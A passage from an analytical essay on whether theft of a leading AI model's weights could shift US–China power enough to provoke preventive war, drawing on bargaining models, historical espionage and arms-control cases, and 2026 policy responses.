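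The first gains from a theft would therefore probably come in cyber operations and intelligence, where the product is software. China's armed forces seem ready to adopt such tools quickly. CNAS cites a documented case in which a Chinese company and the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan cooperated on a system that uses DeepSeek's models. Cyber and intelligence gains alone probably could not move the odds of a major war by 11 points. They would matter most at the start of a conflict, when surprise attacks on an enemy's networks could do the most harm.

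### What East German spies achieved

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson measured how much East Germany's economy gained from industrial spying. They used records of the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. For each industry, they compared the flow of information with changes in the gap between East and West German total factor productivity, which is the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital.

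They found that spying narrowed the gap significantly. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East Germany had been half as productive as West Germany, for instance, it would have been only about 43% as productive without its spies. According to ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, they also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

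This was a useful gain from espionage, but it took about two decades of work and still left East Germany well behind. It offers little support for the idea that a single theft would transform a country's position. Productivity is also only one part of military power, and it changes fairly slowly.

It is less comforting for the leader that most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information, and that it was particularly large in industries already close to the West German frontier. The weights of a leading model would be about as valuable as a single piece of information can be, and Chinese AI developers are close to the frontier. A follower benefits less from theft if it is too far behind to make good use of what it steals, or so nearly level that it has little left to gain. The largest shift would probably come from stealing a model well ahead of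 anything public and giving it to developers who had nearly caught up with the public ones. China's situation in late 2026 is fairly close to this, if the reports about unreleased models are right.

### Keeping up as the leader moves on

A single theft mostly brings forward progress that the follower would have made anyway. If Moonshot would have matched Mythos Preview about ten months later without help, stealing it gains Moonshot ten months, after which the stolen copy is no better than what it could have built itself. If an army needs three years to make good use of a model, theft lets it start ten months earlier, but it still needs the three years. Slow adoption therefore delays the shift in power without necessarily preventing it.

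Meanwhile the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index from January to May 2026. At the long-run average rate of 14 points a year, the leader would gain 8 points in about seven months. But the open models were only four months behind, which suggests that the frontier was moving much faster than average during that period. At that speed, a copy of the leader's best model would be 8 points out of date after four months.

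Distillation is better suited than stealing weights to keeping up with new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS. A thief who wants the next model's weights has to break in again, probably against better defences.

The follower could use the stolen model for AI research, so the benefit might continue after the copy was out of date. The shortage of chips would limit this, as in AI 2027, where DeepCent falls behind again within months. The follower could also distill the model into the products of other Chinese companies. Gul counts dozens that build competitive models, and they already learn from one another. Distillation would spread the gain through the industry and make it harder to reverse, but the leader would be more likely to notice if many companies improved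 at once.

In the running example, a gain that fades is dangerous only if it is large. Suppose a stolen model is ten months ahead of the follower's own, each month adds one percentage point to the follower's chance of winning, and the follower makes full use of the model. The follower's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.5, then falls back as the leader's newer models come into service. The shift is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, less than the 0.10 that both sides save by avoiding war, so it doesn't meet Powell's condition either when the advantage arrives or when it fades. At two points a month, the shift would be worth 0.18. If each change came quickly enough, it would meet the condition both times, giving first the leader and then the follower a reason to fight.

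## Whether the leader would see the shift in time and what it could do short of war

The running example so far has mostly involved a leader that sees the shift coming and must choose between fighting and giving way. A real leader may not notice a theft until it is too late. If it does notice, it can try threats, negotiation or limited attacks before it considers war.

### Deterring a thief who may not be caught

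In Powell's condition, the shift in power happens without either state choosing it, as it might through economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid gains in military power come from a decision to arm. In their 2014 model, a state decides whether to pay for a new weapon that will take time to build. Its rival may or may not detect the work, and must decide whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If there is no war, the two states bargain again under the new balance of power.

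If the shift in power from a new weapon would hurt a rival less than a war would, the rival won't attack even if it is certain that the state is building one. The state then builds the weapon if it is worth the price. If the shift would hurt the rival more than a war would and the work is easy to see, the rival's threat to attack is believable, so the state doesn't build the weapon. War becomes possible when the shift would be large and the state might be able to hide the work. The state may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion.

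The theft in the running example has both of these dangerous features. Suppose that the two states share equally what they save by avoiding war, that the follower gives up 2% of the stakes to steal the model and prepare to use it, and that the leader attacks whenever it finds proof in time. A follower that steals nothing keeps 41% of the stakes. A follower that steals the model ends up with 66% if the leader doesn't catch it in time, and can expect 34% if the leader does. Stealing is therefore worth the risk unless the leader would catch more than about 78% of thefts before the model was in use.

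If war would destroy 20% of the stakes instead of 10%, catching about 65% of thefts would be enough, because the follower would have more to lose. But if war would destroy more than 37.5%, the threat of war would no longer deter theft, because the leader would rather accept the theft than fight. Nuclear weapons could therefore make war over a stolen model very unlikely, but also remove the heaviest penalty for stealing one.

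The leader might well catch too few thefts. The ten people Dean polled gave the US government only about a 47% chance of learning of a theft within a month. Suppose the leader catches half of thefts. The follower would do best to steal if the leader never attacked without proof, but if the leader always attacked, the follower would gain nothing by stealing and the leader would be fighting for no reason. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The follower steals about 31% of the time, and the leader attacks about 82% of the time when it has found no theft. The follower has stolen nothing in about four out of five of the wars the leader starts without proof.

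The leader attacks this often only because war does little damage in the example, but Debs and Monteiro think the same logic led the United States to invade Iraq in 2003. Iraq had repeatedly turned away weapons inspectors, although its pursuit of banned weapons was limited. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) notes that Saddam Hussein had a reason to keep the inspectors out, because they would have recorded where his armaments were and his enemies could have used the information. An innocent follower might refuse to open its data centres to foreign inspectors for the same reason, and look guilty.

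### What the leader could see after a theft

A secret weapons programme takes years and needs factories, suppliers and test sites, any of which might give it away. Copying a model's weights might take days, and the leader would probably have the best chance of catching it by noticing unusual traffic on its own developer's network. Once the weights have been copied, the leader has to look for signs that the follower is using them.

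How easily the leader could detect the follower using a stolen model depends on how many copies the follower runs. The hardware for a single copy would fit in one room. Ten thousand copies would need something like a gigawatt of electricity, and a site of that size is very hard to hide. But the follower may already own such data centres, and satellite images would not show it switching them from its own model to a stolen one. The leader would have to rely on spies, or on hints such as a shortage of chips for commercial customers or a sudden improvement in the follower's hacking. Many of these hints would also appear if the follower had made its own breakthrough.

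Powell's condition applies wherever a gain in power comes from, but the source matters when the leader makes a threat. A follower that expects the leader to punish any rapid progress, honest or not, has no reason to avoid theft in particular. The leader might do better to threaten a response to something it can observe, such as the large-scale production of AI-controlled weapons.

Under such a threat, the follower could still run a few hundred copies in secret, which might be enough for serious cyber operations. The larger gains would have to come from factories and armed forces, where change is slower and more visible, so the leader should usually have some warning of the most important part of the shift. AI research is a worrying exception, because a stolen model could speed up the follower's own research inside existing data centres for months, and the leader might see nothing until a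 much better model appeared.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

A leader that saw the shift coming could ask the follower to give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states would ever refuse. Most bargaining models let states divide only the prize, but in his model an offer also divides the resources that determine each side's chance of winning in the next round. He proves that two states that can bargain this way never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. A rising state's promise to be moderate later is hard to believe, but the leader doesn't have to rely on that promise if the rising state gives up some of its future strength now.

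In the running example, the follower could agree to limit its rise to 11 points, from 0.4 to 0.51. It could then insist on about 46% of the stakes. That is less than the 63% it could insist on after the full rise, but more than the 36% it could expect from the war that the full rise would provoke.

Chadefaux finds many such bargains in history. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets after American shipbuilding alarmed Britain. Complying meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority so that Germany could recover without frightening France. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is more common than the record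 shows, because a state that foresees trouble may quietly build less, leaving no negotiation for historians to find.

A follower that stole a model has less to offer, because even if it deleted one copy of the weights, it might have kept another, and its engineers would remember what they had learned from the model. Chadefaux recognises that states usually can't give up knowledge, training or experience, but he thinks this matters less than it seems because knowledge adds to power mainly when combined with material resources, which states can give up.

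For a stolen model, the most important material resource is computing power. Suppose the military value of AI depends on the model's quality multiplied by the number of chips running it. A follower that had stolen a model twice as good as its own could then restore the old balance by giving up half its chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre much more easily than they can search a country for hidden files. They would also have to rule out undeclared data centres. Patell and Guest, discussing how the United States might prove limits on its own AI, think this could require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

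Even if the leader could verify the bargain, the follower might refuse it. Chips bring in money as well as military power, and Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail when a concession that would satisfy the rival does the state too much harm in other ways. He doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival is also weaker against all the others. If China gave up half its chips to satisfy Washington, it would have fewer to use against India or Japan.

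Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement that many in the army and on the right saw as treason. A Chinese leader who gave up chips over a theft his government had denied might face similar anger.

The follower's patience matters too. Fearon's finding that power can pass between states in small, peaceful steps assumes that both states care equally about the future. Chadefaux shows that war can occur if they don't, because a patient declining state wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and an impatient rising state won't make one. He suggests that autocratic leaders are probably more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair, though he warns that nobody can observe patience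 directly. If China stole a model from the United States, the democracy would be declining and the autocracy rising. An American breakthrough that China couldn't match would fit his description closely, which gives some support to the idea that a leader pulling ahead is more dangerous than a follower catching up.

### Making a promise believable

A follower that kept its new power would have to convince the leader that it would not exploit it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise credible if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Many of the measures they consider face the power shift problem, because the gains from breaking the promise would be so large that hardly any penalty could outweigh them.

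A follower that has only caught up can more easily commit to a bargain, because it still has to live with other strong states, including a leader that has its own copy of the model. In the running example, the follower could insist on 63% of the stakes after the shift, and the leader needs it to accept 46%. If the follower would lose something worth at least 17% of the stakes by breaking that bargain, it has reason to keep its word. The type shift problem is no easier, though, because the follower's government or its aims may still change.

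Patell and Guest explain why making a sacrifice would not be enough to show peaceful intentions. A state that planned to exploit its advantage would gain even more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive war, so it would make the sacrifice just as readily. The penalty has to fall only on a state that breaks its promise. Damage to the state's reputation would be such a penalty, but only if the promise was public, so it would not work for a follower that denies the theft.

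Escrow looks more suitable. A third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. In one version that Patell and Guest describe, the state making the promise would place many AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could still use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. Patell and Guest worry about how much to put at risk, when to return it, and whether a state with an overwhelming advantage could simply take it back.

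Those worries are smaller for a follower that has only caught up. It would probably be too weak to recover its chips by force without serious risk. The arrangement might also need to last only a year or two, because a stolen model goes out of date, unless the follower stole again. But the two sides would have to agree on what counted as a breach, and the follower would have to accept an arrangement that strongly suggested it had stolen something.

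Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad were already in a somewhat similar position, since the United States could press the host countries to cut them off. Washington used up some of that leverage when it restricted their access in November 2026, because it can no longer threaten to impose those restrictions.

Some of Patell and Guest's other proposals would work poorly for a thief. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how AI models should behave. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo training based on such documents, and the leader would know that. They also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, but this would reassure rivals only because Congress can sometimes check a president, and China's legislature has no comparable independence.

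These proposals may do more good if used by the leader, for whom Patell and Guest designed them. China would have less reason to attack or steal if it were more confident that the United States would not use a lead to destroy or subjugate it. Patell and Guest think even a modest increase in confidence may be enough to keep rivals from fighting, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is even possible.

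### Limited attacks that prevent a larger war

A leader that can't get a bargain it trusts could use a small amount of force to slow the follower down. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, uses the title word for limited attacks that weaken a rising state, and argues that they can prevent wars. If the state's rise would otherwise rule out every peaceful bargain, hassling can shrink the shift in power until a bargain is possible again, and both sides may end up better off than they would after a full war. Scholars and officials often regard small military operations as dangerous, however, because mistakes can turn them into wars.

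Suppose that sabotaging the follower's data centres makes each side lose 2% of the stakes and limits the follower's rise to 0.45 instead of 0.7. After losses, the leader can then keep up to 57.5%, compared with 54% from war, and the follower gets at least 38.5%, compared with 36%. The follower would much rather have neither, but both sides prefer sabotage to war.

Schram's examples are Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, American operations against Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The last two show that hassling may only postpone a war, since Iraq and Ukraine both later suffered full-scale invasions. Israel and Syria did not fight a larger war over the reactor after the 2007 raid. It was a single building, and Syria did not replace it.

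A stolen model differs from that reactor because the follower could buy new chips and load another copy of the weights, so the leader would have to keep attacking for as long as the copy was useful. That might be only a year or so, whereas a nuclear weapon built from stolen designs remains dangerous for decades. Limited attacks might therefore work better against a stolen model than their modest physical effects suggest, if the follower did not steal again or use the time to train something better.

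*Hassling as Money Burning* offers a different explanation of why minor conflict can keep the peace. It assumes that some low-level attacks would continue even after a larger war, which makes victory worth less and weakens the motive for starting one. In the AI case, a leader might expect hackers loyal to a defeated follower to keep attacking its networks, so it would gain less from winning.

But skill at limited attacks can also backfire. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned inspectors away. The operation seemed a success, but Schram suggests that it may have emboldened Saddam to keep obstructing inspections, because he came to expect more bombing rather than an invasion. In the 2020 model, a rising state doesn't know how much it can arm before its rival responds. When the rival becomes visibly better at small attacks, war looks less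 likely, and the rising state may arm more. The rival also becomes more predictable, so it can no longer bluff about going to war. Similarly, if a leader were known for cyber sabotage, a thief might expect nothing worse than damaged servers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to maintain a standing threat to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. The states would covertly disrupt the rival's training runs and, if that failed, damage its data centres. It is not clear that this threat would prevent theft, because a follower with a stolen copy has only caught up with the leader and has not tried to dominate.

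Researchers at RAND have criticised the scheme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about it would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The first state to reach superintelligence might also be able to block the attack. Both states would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

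He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence gets the logic backwards. The Cold War powers avoided direct war because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. But the central threat in deterrence by sabotage is to strike first.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that because the two countries can't see each other's work clearly, one might miss an advance that would let the other dominate, or mistake ordinary activity for a threat and sabotage it. States can make the same two errors in Debs and Monteiro's model.

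A confirmed theft would remove part of Mazarr's objection, because copying a model's weights is a definite event, whereas progress towards superintelligence is a matter of degree. His doubts about targets would remain, because the small clusters needed for cyber operations would probably survive an attack. The leader might still find and damage the largest data centres, which would limit mass use of the stolen model.

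Mazarr wants both governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants them to improve their intelligence gathering and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI industries harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave little reason for a sudden attack. Model theft fits this argument less well, because it is one of the few ways a state's abilities could still jump in a single step.

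*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar emphasis on resilience, together with new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The leader has the model first and can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, so a thief who later copies the model finds fewer of them. Unlike threats or sabotage, this makes the shift smaller even if the leader never learns of the theft, and it gives the follower no new reason to feel threatened. But resilience can't offset everything a stolen model might do for a rival's research or weapons production, and weaknesses often take longer to repair than to find.

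Cooperation will be difficult even where both governments would benefit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each chooses sabotage when they play the game only once. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike.

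Root finds better conditions for cooperation once he adds dangers to both countries, including misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, and the spread of dangerous models. Model theft by criminals or terrorists is one such danger. The United States and China could keep spying on each other's laboratories and still share an interest in keeping other thieves out.

### How governments responded in 2026

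In 2026, the United States answered China's catch-up mainly with public accusations and trade restrictions. Anthropic made its first accusations of distillation in February, the three US security agencies issued their joint advisory in September, and the restrictions on data centres abroad followed in November. China has warned of countermeasures.

These are ordinary tools of economic rivalry, and they fit the view that gradual catch-up gives governments time to respond without force. They are weaker evidence about theft. Distillers have to send their questions through the American developers' services, where the developers can watch the traffic, yet seven months passed between Anthropic's February accusation and the joint advisory. A thief who has copied the weights no longer needs those services and might be using the model in less than seven months. But officials may have responded slowly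 only because they didn't regard distillation as an emergency, and they might react much faster to the loss of an unreleased model.

The chip restrictions address theft more directly, because they limit what a follower can do with a stolen model even if no one detects the theft. Schram notes that hassling works much like sanctions and containment in other models of rising powers. Restrictions on chips weaken a rival in this way, without the danger of a missile strike. But they hamper a follower's honest research as much as its use of stolen models. A follower that can't get enough chips to keep up on its own has more reason to steal, and if it expects the gap to keep growing, it may also start to fear the kind of decline that gives a state a motive to fight.

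If the United States has already made accusations and restricted chips when it discovers a theft, it may also have fewer mild responses left. It can tighten those measures, but at some point the next step up is sabotage.
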